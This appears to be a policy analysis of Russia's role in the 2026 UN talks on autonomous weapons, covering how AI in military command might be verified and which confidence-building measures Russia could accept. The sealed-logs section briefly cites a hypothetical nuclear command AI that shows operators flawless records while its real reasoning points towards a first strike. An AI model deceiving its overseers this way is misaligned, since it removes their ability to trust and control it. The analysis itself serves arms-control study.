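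Russia has objected to some UN resolutions on AI but has also proposed one of its own, on governing AI. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, adopted the draft in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. *Kommersant* reports that the text leaves out military uses and calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Five months earlier, Russia had called it counterproductive to bring human rights law into talks on military AI. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy permanent representative, said the draft's supporters wanted a digital future without "diktat" by certain countries and corporations.

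### What was at stake in Geneva

The CCW has five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. A sixth could set binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block it.

The convention's expert group, the GGE, spent three years on preparatory work. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the draft report that was before the group at its last session. The draft would have banned the use of autonomous weapons whose effects a user cannot anticipate and limit as international humanitarian law requires. It also contained specific measures for human judgement and control, realistic testing, and requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Russia had objected to those four criteria in 2025.

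The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thought the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations, but wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also wanted to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A bus carrying soldiers, by contrast, is a lawful target only while it carries them, and an autonomous weapon could strike it after they have got off.

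The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting. Russia therefore accepted the report. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, however, Løvold (2026) calls it heavily watered down and blames both countries.

Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. His account of the conference is the most detailed available, and its outline mostly agrees with news agency reports, but his side lost and his judgements reflect that.

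In October a coalition of 50 states, including Brazil, France, Germany and Mexico, had asked for a strict negotiating mandate. *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of *Guardian* reporting on the website Bot Mutiny, says they wanted an expert group to meet for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. The existing group had only ten days in 2026.

### The quarrel over observers

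The dispute began the week before the conference, at two routine meetings about mines, booby traps and explosive remnants of war. Russia would not agree to the agenda or the rules of procedure unless the other parties restricted when observer organisations could speak. The parties did not adopt an agenda at either meeting.

Russia was mainly objecting to the European Union, an observer at CCW meetings since 1995, which has often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, a Russian representative accused the EU of abusing its status to "politicise the discussion". He set three conditions:

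- Observers would speak only in a single segment at the end of the day.
- They would have to speak in a "non-politicised manner".
- If any state complained of a breach, the whole segment would stop.

Ireland, as holder of the EU Council presidency, called this a prospective veto over what observers could say. Germany argued that it would take power from the conference president. The United States, Britain and Panama also objected.

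The EU does use technical meetings to criticise Russia, so the complaint has some basis. But all 27 EU members are parties to the convention and could make the same criticisms even if the EU lost its speaking slot. The conditions would have harmed the Red Cross and campaign groups more, since Russia could have ended their segment along with the EU's.

When the Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda there as well, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Its objections forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, Reuters reports in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Much of the bargaining moved to private talks, so information about Russia's objections on the last night comes largely from diplomats and observers rather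 than a public record.

### From "negotiate a protocol" to "elaborate an instrument"

The main proposal early in the week was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Løvold says a clear majority backed it and a dozen states wanted it done in one year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. Reuters reports that around 100 states support binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counted 98, but Jurist, a legal news site, says this includes states that were only open to negotiating.

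The text then shrank draft by draft, in Løvold's account:

| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | To negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | To negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly "specify" and "codify" existing law |
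| Friday night | First a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | To "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | To "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

The alternative wording that appeared on Thursday, "consider and formulate", would not have changed the expert group's task. The group was already "considering and formulating" elements of an instrument under its expiring mandate, which Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* quotes.

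By two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft no longer committed anyone to a binding treaty, but Russia reportedly still refused two expressions. One was "negotiate", which suggests that states are working towards an agreement they mean to adopt. The other was "prohibitions and restrictions", which UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for in a video message to the conference, according to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). That phrase also nearly repeats the convention's full name, which begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons".

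Delegates said among themselves that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. This may have been true, but saying so also helps a negotiator because it leaves the other side to make the concessions. The majority made several concessions that night.

The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Only then will states decide whether it should be a binding protocol or something voluntary. This goes slightly further than the old mandate, under which the group worked only on elements of an instrument.

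The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, presented the result as a success for diplomacy in a divided world. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a binding treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarizes the *Guardian* as reporting that the talks had collapsed. "Collapsed" is too strong for a meeting that agreed on two more years of drafting, though it fairly describes what happened to the majority's original plan. Russia can still reject any draft and refuse to make an agreement binding.

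### How much of this was American?

After Russia held up the agenda, the United States proposed spending five years discussing non-binding guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The United States generally prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with international humanitarian law, which is close to the Russian position on human control. Israel also opposed binding rules.

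The United States and Russia did not work together on everything. The United States criticised Russia's conditions for observers and was at least willing to discuss voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covered the technology, and it had earlier opposed even a code of conduct.

It is hard to say whether Russia or the United States mattered more. Løvold blames both in his headline and describes both as gradually weakening the text, but he says Russia alone refused the word "negotiate" in the last hours. The evidence supports calling Russia the last obstacle, but not the only one. A delegation that dislikes a text can stay quiet while another is already refusing it, so nobody outside the room can know whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock draft.

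### Why Russia resists

The simplest explanation is military. Russia relies heavily on drones and is already trying out targeting software in combat, so a treaty on machines that select targets could restrict weapons it wants within a year or two. The Associated Press similarly writes that Russia, like the United States, wants more freedom to develop such weapons.

Anna Nadibaidze, whose 2022 study covers Russia's statements in the CCW from 2014 to March 2022, finds this explanation incomplete. She argues that if Russia believes it is behind the United States and China in military AI, it ought to welcome limits on its competitors. Her argument is not decisive, because a government that expects its rivals to cheat gains little from a ban, especially one on software, and a government at war will care more about next year's drones than about long-term competition.

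Military interest explains less well why Russia refused the draft at two in the morning. The draft would not have taken any drones out of use, and even if talks had begun, Russia could have vetoed the result in 2028. Moscow may have feared that negotiations would gather momentum, but stalling could also lead to a treaty, negotiated outside the CCW. Campaigners took landmines and cluster munitions out of the CCW and obtained separate treaties in 1997 and 2008, and the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross has already urged Norway to prepare a parallel process for autonomous weapons. Russia could stay out of such a treaty, as it has stayed out of the other two, but it would then have no say in what the treaty contained. If Moscow cared only about its own freedom of action, it might not mind a treaty that restricted its European neighbours.

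Nadibaidze also attributes Russia's statements to a concern with status. In her reading, the government sees Russia as a great power in a world with several centres of power, and expects the others to treat it as an equal. Such a government would resent any rule that a group of states wrote without its consent. In 2018 Russia warned against dividing weapons into "good" and "bad" ones according to the political preferences of a particular group. In 2017 it had accepted that the concept of meaningful human control might be useful to the discussion, but by 2019 it was calling such ideas purely subjective and warning that some states could use them to serve narrow national interests.

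This explanation fits the quarrel over the EU well, since the quarrel was about who may speak and in what order. It also accounts for Russia's attachment to consensus, under which Russia can block a decision that the other 127 parties support. But the study is interpretive, and Nadibaidze does not claim to show that identity caused the policy. Almost any Russian objection could count as a defence of status. India, Israel and the United States, which do not share Russia's history, have also resisted new rules.

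Russia also seems to value consensus mostly in forums where it would otherwise lose a vote. Its own resolution on civilian AI passed in the General Assembly despite 57 votes against, although divided votes are normal there.

A related explanation is that Russian officials believe the rules exist to hold Russia back. They object more to the effect of the rules than to who writes them. In 2017 Vladimir Yermakov, then head of Russia's delegation, said that the convention on cluster munitions had a definition tailored to states trying to keep "one-sided military and technical advantages". Chumakov made a similar complaint nine years later in his remark about "diktat".

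The suspicion makes some sense for technical standards, which the countries with the best AI companies would probably write. It makes much less sense for the proposal of November 2026, because Brazil, Mexico, Panama and Austria do not lead the world in military AI, and the country that does was resisting the treaty alongside Russia. Russian officials could still sincerely believe it.

The last explanation, the breakdown of relations since 2022, has the best evidence on matters of procedure. The two meetings that Russia stalled in the week before the conference were about mines and unexploded shells, so AI cannot have been the reason. In March 2022, weeks after the full-scale invasion, the Russian delegation had already refused to move forward in the GGE.

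The breakdown cannot explain the substance of Russia's position, because Russia was already rejecting a treaty, a new protocol and a code of conduct between 2017 and 2021. Before the war, it still took part in the ordinary business of the talks, and in 2019 it joined a consensus on eleven guiding principles for autonomous weapons. Now it sometimes blocks that business, although it joined the consensus on the GGE's reports in 2023 and September 2026.

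On present evidence, Russia opposes a treaty mostly because of its military interests and its suspicion of Western rules, and it obstructs meetings mostly because of the war. Its concern for status probably affects how it objects more than whether it objects.

### What Russian specialists say

Russia's diplomats present its objections as purely legal, arguing that existing law is sufficient, but its civilian experts are more candid about motives. Vadim Kozyulin worked on new technologies at the PIR Center, a Moscow arms control institute, before he moved to the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy. In 2019 he argued from military need rather than law, writing that Russia could not afford to save money on military AI because savings today could mean "a catastrophic strategic loss tomorrow".

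In the same year, Kozyulin described Russian officials as seeing arms control talks, including those on autonomous weapons, through an "anti-Russian prism". His phrase leaves open the possibility that the bias is partly in how officials see the talks, whereas a diplomat would say that the talks really are biased. He also takes the dangers of military AI more seriously than the official papers do.

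In 2020, Nikolai Markotkin and Elena Chernenko attributed Russia's opposition to a ban partly to lobbying for the domestic defence industry, and added that most drone-producing countries behave the same way. If they are right, some of the resistance comes from manufacturers protecting their contracts, and appealing to Russia's security or prestige would not remove it.

None of these writers called for Russia to accept a binding treaty, and the two arguments about motives date from before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Begishev's draft ban of April 2026 departs much further from official policy. The specialists closest to government seem to disagree with the diplomats mainly about how serious the dangers are and how honest to be about Russia's reasons.

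### Evidence that could separate the motives

The expert group's sessions in 2027 and 2028 will provide some tests of whether military interest is the main reason for Russia's refusal. For example, a draft might exempt the kinds of drone and loitering munition that both armies now use in Ukraine. Military interest would look like the main reason if Russia then became more flexible, but that explanation would be much less convincing if it objected just as strongly.

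Changing who proposes the rules could also test Russia's motives. If Russia accepted requirements for testing and human intervention from China or Brazil after rejecting the same ones from a European state, that would point to status or suspicion as the reason for its refusal, because the effect on Russian weapons would be the same. Separating status from suspicion would require offering Russia a prominent role, such as helping to draft the text, without changing the content. Russia might accept if it mainly wanted recognition, but not if it thought the content harmful.

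The dispute over observers should be the easiest to interpret. If the parties settle it and Russia lets meetings proceed while still opposing a treaty, its obstruction was mostly about the war and the EU. If Russia finds a new procedural objection each time, it was probably using procedure to avoid the subject.

Internal Russian documents would be better evidence than any of this. The delegation's instructions for 20 and 21 November would show whether it really lacked authority to accept the word "negotiate", and which ministry had withheld that authority. A Defence Ministry objection listing particular weapons would support the military explanation, while a Foreign Ministry cable about precedent and equality would support Nadibaidze's. Such papers may stay secret for decades, so for now outsiders have to judge by what Russia does when the wording, sponsor or forum changes.

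## What could inspectors verify about AI in command?

Inspectors could check some physical facts about Russian command, such as whether a person has to close a switch before a launch order can go through. They could also check that a program is the one Russia declared. But they could not establish whether an officer understands the program's recommendations, which is what supporters of meaningful human control care about most. Nuclear missiles are much easier to inspect. From 2011 to 2020, American inspectors could go to a Russian missile base at short notice, choose a missile and count its warheads, and Russian inspectors could do the same in the United States.

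### How New START counted warheads

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not.

The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how the United States and Russia checked each other's figures. They exchanged a detailed database of weapons and their locations, and notified each other of changes. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. Russia also gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could watch for it.

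Each side could then make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites that held only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles, which each carry one warhead back through the atmosphere. The hosts could cover these vehicles as long as the inspectors could still count them, so the inspectors learned the number of warheads but nothing about their design.

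New START was the first treaty under which inspectors directly counted the warheads on a missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. But the negotiators agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, though it could carry 16 to 20, because both countries normally kept bomber weapons in storage and inspectors would have found nothing to count. Anyone who drafts rules for AI in command will face the same choice between an accurate measure and a rough one that inspectors can check.

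By February 2023, the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications under New START, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

### Suspension and expiry

Both sides agreed to pause the inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States asked to resume them in August 2022, Russia exempted all of its facilities. It argued that American visa and travel restrictions kept Russian inspectors out, so only the United States could inspect. Washington replied that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from travelling, and that the treaty allowed exemptions only for specific problems at specific sites. In November Russia also postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission because of the general state of relations.

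In February 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. The Foreign Ministry accused the United States of seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" but promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded by withholding its own data and notifications.

The two countries could still learn a good deal about each other's nuclear forces without inspectors, but satellites would not help them check software in the same way. Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* (2023) judged that each side could probably count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers fairly well with satellites and other national means, but would grow less sure about warheads. In its *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), the US State Department could not give totals for Russian weapons or certify that Russia was complying.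 It still judged "with high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, according to Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its central limits for another year, and Trump had called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally answered (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Six days later, a senior American official denied that there was any "gentlemen's agreement" to do so (RFE/RL, *New START*).

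Neither government has ruled out a successor. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026)). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026)). Putin said it would not force countries to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

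American inspectors currently have no right to enter a Russian missile base. Besides satellites and Lavrov's conditional promise, the two countries have agreements from 1988 and 1989 to notify each other of missile launches and major strategic exercises.

### Why software is harder to inspect

Inspectors can use measurements to distinguish missiles that look alike. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount how experts told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what the parts of a neural network do, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

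Software is also easy to copy and change. A soldier can copy a targeting program to a memory card in seconds, so deleting it in front of inspectors proves very little. An update can turn a permitted program into a forbidden one overnight, and another can reverse the change. Russia has complained about a similar problem with submarines. To comply with New START, the US Navy sealed four of the 24 launch tubes on its Ohio-class submarines, and Russian officials worried that they could not regularly check whether the tubes were still sealed, according to TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*. It is unclear how much work reopening a tube would take, but restoring a deleted program takes minutes.

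A weapon's autonomy can sometimes change without any change to its software. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) note in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that a loitering munition may switch between attacking only with a person's authorisation and attacking by itself, depending on the mission. An inspector could therefore find exactly the declared program and still not know which mode the unit uses in battle.

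Secrecy makes inspection even harder, because an enemy with a copy of a targeting model can test decoys on it, whereas knowing that a missile has four warheads does little to help anyone stop it. Fujimoto and Benz compare AI to biological weapons, for which decades of negotiation have failed to produce an inspection system. In both fields, civilian and military researchers use much the same techniques, and many companies and laboratories can do the work.

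Inspectors would also need an agreed definition of what they were verifying. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that states still have no shared understanding of "human control" or of a human "in" or "on" the loop. By contrast, New START's negotiators were able to agree on what counted as one warhead, though they had to invent a counting rule for bombers.

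Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that many of the ideal verification methods are not yet feasible, but that physical access can often substitute for them. For example, inspectors could visit a data centre instead of relying on a monitoring chip that does not yet exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, though it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. However, both works mainly address large-scale civilian AI, and inspectors could visit a data centre far more easily than a nuclear command post.

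### Consent switches and separate launch circuits

A consent switch is a physical switch that a person must close before a launch order can go through. The most convincing arrangement would put the computers that analyse warnings and suggest responses on one network and send launch orders over a separate circuit with no data connection to that network. If the circuit were made of fixed electrical parts instead of running a program, a hacker could not alter it remotely, because changing it would require replacing the parts.

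Inspectors would check this by tracing the wiring and testing whether any signal could get through while the switch was open. If none could, this would show that software could not send a launch order by that route unless a person acted. Few other methods could provide such definite evidence of human control.

Russia could evade the check by building a second route that inspectors never saw. Its backup system, Perimeter, already provides a second route, so inspectors would also have to cover Perimeter's reserve command posts. Officers could also leave the switch closed during a crisis, or close it whenever an instruction to do so appeared on a screen.

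The inspection would expose the location, layout and equipment of some of the most secret places in Russia. The hosts could cover sensitive parts, as they did with warheads, or show an identical installation at a training centre, but the inspectors would need proof that it was identical. Even friendly countries find such arrangements difficult. In 2010 and 2011 the United States and Britain sponsored an exercise in which participants acted as hosts and inspectors at the dismantling of a warhead. Their confidence in the process was easy to disrupt, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

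The commander of Russia's missile forces says that its launch system is automated but not automatic, so in principle an inspection would only confirm what Russia already claims. But Russian nuclear doctrine includes deliberate uncertainty about how Russia would respond, and access to real command posts seems very unlikely. A demonstration on training equipment is more plausible but would prove less.

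The method has little use at the front. When an officer approves a target on a tablet, the button exists only in software, so inspectors have no separate wire to trace.

### Fingerprints of declared software

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a standard calculation produces from a file. One common type is always 64 characters long, whether the file is a one-page letter or a huge neural network. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its fingerprint.

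Russia could give its treaty partners digital fingerprints of all the programs it allows in certain headquarters. An inspector would later choose a computer there, have its software fingerprinted and compare the result with the list. A match would show that the program was one Russia had declared. The inspector would never see the code, much as covers on a missile's warheads let inspectors count them without seeing them.

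A plain fingerprint could still reveal which model a headquarters uses. If a Russian headquarters were using an unmodified copy of a public model such as Qwen, anyone could download Qwen, fingerprint it and notice the match. Russia could prevent this by mixing a secret random number into the calculation, which makes the fingerprint what cryptographers call a commitment. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, combine commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which let one side prove a statement about hidden data without showing the data. Their system would track warheads without intrusive inspections. It suits warheads because a limit on them can be checked by counting, but no calculation on a file can prove that a commander thinks before he approves a strike.

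The two sides would also have to trust the machine that calculated the fingerprint. Russia would not let a foreign inspector plug a device into a command server, and an inspector could not rely on a Russian computer that might display the right fingerprint whatever was stored on it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method for data centres that records fingerprints of everything passing between a cluster of computers and the outside world, so neither side has to trust the processors inside. These records are raw evidence of what the cluster did, which others can use later to check compliance. The method might work for a large centre that trains military models, but it would not work for thousands of tablets in dugouts, because they have no single link to monitor.

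Software updates would cause the most practical trouble. Russia would have to declare every corrected version of Svod before anyone installed it, or soldiers would break the agreement by fixing a bug. Retraining a neural network on last week's drone footage would also change its fingerprint. A grace period for urgent updates would help the army but would also give a cheater time to use a forbidden program.

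Diplomats have not proposed anything this strict. The UN expert group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, asks states to conduct their own reviews of significant changes to a weapon's targeting functions. It encourages them to voluntarily share how they conduct legal reviews, with allowances for national security and commercial secrets.

### What 10 or 45 inspections would find

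Inspectors could not fingerprint every computer in the Russian army, so they would have to take a sample. Suppose 5 percent of units carry undeclared software. If the inspectors choose units at random and always recognise the software when it is there, each inspection has a 95 percent chance of finding nothing. The chance that ten inspections find at least one violation is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

So ten inspections, the number New START allowed each year at bases with deployed weapons, would miss the cheating more often than not. Inspectors would need 45 for a 90 percent chance of finding it, which would take four and a half years at that rate. The result depends heavily on how widespread the cheating is:

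| Share of units with undeclared software | Chance that 10 inspections find it | Chance that 45 inspections find it | Inspections needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | more than 99% | 11 |
| 5% | 40% | 90% | 45 |
| 1% | 10% | 36% | 230 |

Sampling therefore works best for finding software that an army has distributed widely. Inspectors would find a program on their first inspection if it had been sent to every user of Svod, but one used by a few special units could stay hidden for decades.

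The figures also assume that inspectors always recognise undeclared software. If they recognised it only half the time, ten inspections would have a 22 percent chance of success, and a 90 percent chance would require 91. Inspectors would also need a complete list of units to choose from. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that international nuclear inspectors check declarations for both correctness and completeness. A random sample can test whether the declarations about listed units are correct, but it will never include a unit that Russia left off the list.

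Even 45 inspections that found no violations would show only what was on the chosen computers on the days of the visits. A unit with a few hours' warning could install the declared version, pass the check and then restore the forbidden one. Removing warheads from a missile takes much longer, and satellites may detect the work. Inspectors could seal a computer as soon as they chose it, but the unit could switch versions before they reached the headquarters. Because the 45 visits would be spread over more than four years, the software might also change dozens of times between the first and the last.

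Nuclear command has so few important sites that inspectors would want to see all of them, so sampling hardly matters. The difficulty is getting access to any of them.

### Sealed logs

Designers can protect a log of what a program displayed and who approved the result by including in each timestamped entry a fingerprint of the previous one. Nobody can then change an old entry without changing every later one. If Russia sent the newest fingerprint to a foreign government each day, it could keep the log secret but could not rewrite it later without being caught.

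Suppose a Russian drone aimed at a Ukrainian depot crosses the border and hits a barracks in Romania. Russia says the strike was an accident. It opens an hour of the log, and experts from both sides check it against the fingerprints. They find that an officer approved the depot as the target, that the drone lost its satellite signal, and that the software then mistook the barracks for the depot. The log would also show if the officer had taken only two seconds to approve the target.

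This could serve Russia's own interests. Fujimoto and Benz cite the fear that if an AI accident looked like an attack, a government would find it very hard to calm the crisis because it could not convincingly explain what had gone wrong. A log that Russia could not have altered would be much more persuasive than a statement from the Defence Ministry.

But a log contains only what its designers chose to record. A unit could run a second program that kept no log, or claim that the enemy had destroyed the computer, which will often be true in war. Fujimoto and Benz also imagine a nuclear command system that shows its operators flawless records of secure procedures while the model's real reasoning points towards a first strike. The log would accurately show what the operators saw, but not how the model reasoned.

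Opening a log would disclose sensor data, positions and working methods, though only for the hour in question. Russia objects to "traceability" as an international criterion for military AI, so it would probably refuse an obligation to keep logs for foreigners. It might still open a log voluntarily when the contents helped its case. Other governments would then learn to treat its failure to open other logs as a bad sign, which gives Russia a reason not to open the first one.

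### Witnessed tests

Observers could watch the software at work on a test range without needing access to its code. They might cut the radio link to a drone and see whether it abandons the attack, or feed a false missile alarm into a warning system and see whether it waits for an officer.

Russia already lists testing in realistic conditions as a way to exercise human control, so it could invite observers to such tests without accepting a new principle. Observers would need to see many trials for the tests to prove much. If a drone obeyed the order to stop in all 59 trials, they could be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than 5 percent of the time. To be equally confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time, they would need 299 trials without a failure.

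The trials would also have to resemble combat. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that AI weapons may perform worse in war than in exercises, and that their performance can drift after deployment. A targeting model trained on data from forests could misidentify vehicles in a desert. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) examines systems that pursue goals through many steps they choose themselves. It lists usual assumptions that such systems challenge, including that behaviour is repeatable and that test evidence stays current.

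Russia could easily cheat on witnessed tests by demonstrating a careful version of the software and deploying another, or by writing software that behaves differently on a test range. Software fingerprints would help inspectors detect a swapped version, since they could check the software in the field against the version observers recorded at the test. But fingerprints would not help detect software that changes its behavior, because the file would be the same in both places.

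Observers would also learn when the system fails, which would be very useful to an enemy. Russia could protect its secrets by limiting the tests to stopping and switching off the weapon, and leaving out target recognition. But then observers would not learn whether the weapon can distinguish a howitzer from a tractor.

### Staff and exercises

To look for evidence that people make the decisions, inspectors could count the officers on duty at a command post, examine the shift rota and watch an exercise to see whether a person approves orders before they go out. Intelligence services could follow some of this from outside by studying satellite images, movements and radio traffic. The 1989 agreement on advance notice of major strategic exercises helps them know when to look. In 2023 the US State Department said it was still giving Russia these notices, even though it had stopped sending many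 of those required by New START.

Timing could be especially revealing. If a headquarters that regularly took four minutes to pass on a strike order began taking five seconds, inspectors would have good reason to ask what had changed. There might be an innocent explanation, such as officers having approved the targets in advance, as they often do with fixed sites.

Staff numbers are harder to interpret. A drop in operators may reflect a newer radar that needs fewer of them, rather than a change in who judges the alarm. A command post could also keep a full shift of officers who approve whatever the computer recommends. And Russia could stage a slow, careful exercise for visitors but use a faster procedure in war.

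This option would reveal less than access to software or wiring, and much of it needs no Russian consent. It also fits the missile forces commander's assurance that duty shifts will remain necessary. But it provides circumstantial evidence, which could support a suspicion that machines had taken over a decision but could hardly dispel one.

### Counting military computers

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling. Inspectors can count these chips, so many proposals for international AI agreements start with them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews ways of tracking the chips and enforcing a threshold above which a state must account for its computing power. Fujimoto and Benz suggest applying limits of this kind only to military systems. They think computing power may be more closely related to risk in military AI than in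 AI generally, but say this hypothesis still needs testing.

Tracking specialised AI chips would be poorly suited to verifying AI in Russian command. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves out ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards, but Russian artillery software runs on Windows laptops and Android tablets. A network that recognises vehicles needs far less computing power than a leading language model. Russia could also train its models in a civilian data centre, or download models that others had trained, and its military computers would show no trace of the training.

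A count of Russia's computing hardware would give foreign governments a rough idea of how much military AI Russia could develop or run at once, but it would not show whether a person approves strikes. It would also reveal how short of computing power Russia is. Russian specialists complain about this shortage, and the government may not want other countries to know its exact size.

Russia's 2026 working paper objects to both "discriminatory export control mechanisms" and "arbitrary international oversight". Chip tracking could easily look like both to Moscow, especially if American companies supplied the chips. An equal ceiling on military computing might favour Russia, because the United States would reach it first. Washington would be unlikely to propose one for the same reason.

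### Would Russia let inspectors in?

The working paper says that states should exchange information on military AI "exclusively on a voluntary basis". If Russia applied this strictly, it would reject any duty to declare software, keep logs or invite observers. Its objection to "arbitrary" oversight is narrower. New START's inspections, for example, were not arbitrary in any ordinary sense, because the two governments had negotiated the procedures, listed the sites and given each other the same number of visits. Russia wrote the paper for UN discussions, where many states would help make the rules. It may be more flexible in a bilateral treaty, but it has not said so.

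A right to demand inspections at any time is probably unattainable, and it may be less useful than it seems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand "challenge inspections" of one another, but nobody has ever carried one out.

Russia has accepted foreign inspectors at its most important bases when its own inspectors got the same access. In August 2022 it complained that it had lost that equality. But within six months it was citing the whole of American policy towards it as its reason for refusing inspections, and Washington's offer to receive Russian inspectors did not change its position. Any inspections of command software would depend on the same relationship, and if they stopped, satellites would be much less help.

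The option that best fits Russia's record is a small exchange of fingerprints for software close to nuclear weapons, such as programs that process missile warnings. It would reveal little, both sides could declare the same number of programs, and nuclear systems probably change less often than drones at the front. Inspectors could confirm only that the declared files had not changed. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends starting with this kind of incomplete system for AI, so that governments have the authority and experience to close the gaps when they want to. It also calls for developing secure ways to check hardware without exposing secrets.

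Negotiations over a successor to New START could raise the subject of AI in command even if nobody planned it. Liang reports that the United States wants the next treaty to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including "novel" ones. These would presumably include Poseidon, an autonomous underwater vehicle. Negotiators could count Poseidons like any other weapon, but they might also ask what the vehicle's software can decide.

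Reciprocal inspections would be a problem for Washington too. If Americans traced the wiring of a Russian command post, Russians would expect to do the same in an American one. In 2025 both governments voted against a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, even though it did not call for inspections.

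## Which confidence-building measures could Russia accept?

Russia would most easily accept measures that require no concessions from it, such as a shared glossary of military AI terms or a voluntary exchange of information on how countries review weapons. Other countries would gain little from either. A channel for reporting AI incidents and a short declaration that people decide whether to use nuclear weapons look more promising, because they resemble agreements and official statements Russia already has.

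None of these measures would limit weapons or involve inspections. Fujimoto and Benz suspect it may be too early for AI arms control, since governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They point to confidence-building as another Cold War tool.

Four questions help to judge each measure: whether it fits Russian doctrine, whether it leaves Russia free to run its own forces, what other countries would gain from it, and how it could fail.

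### What Russia has offered to discuss

In its June 2026 working paper, Russia wrote that it did not object to a multilateral dialogue on military AI and listed "transparency and confidence-building measures" among the possible topics. It also wanted states to agree on terminology, including the line between civilian and military AI. It noted that Article 36 allows for a voluntary exchange of good practice on weapon reviews.

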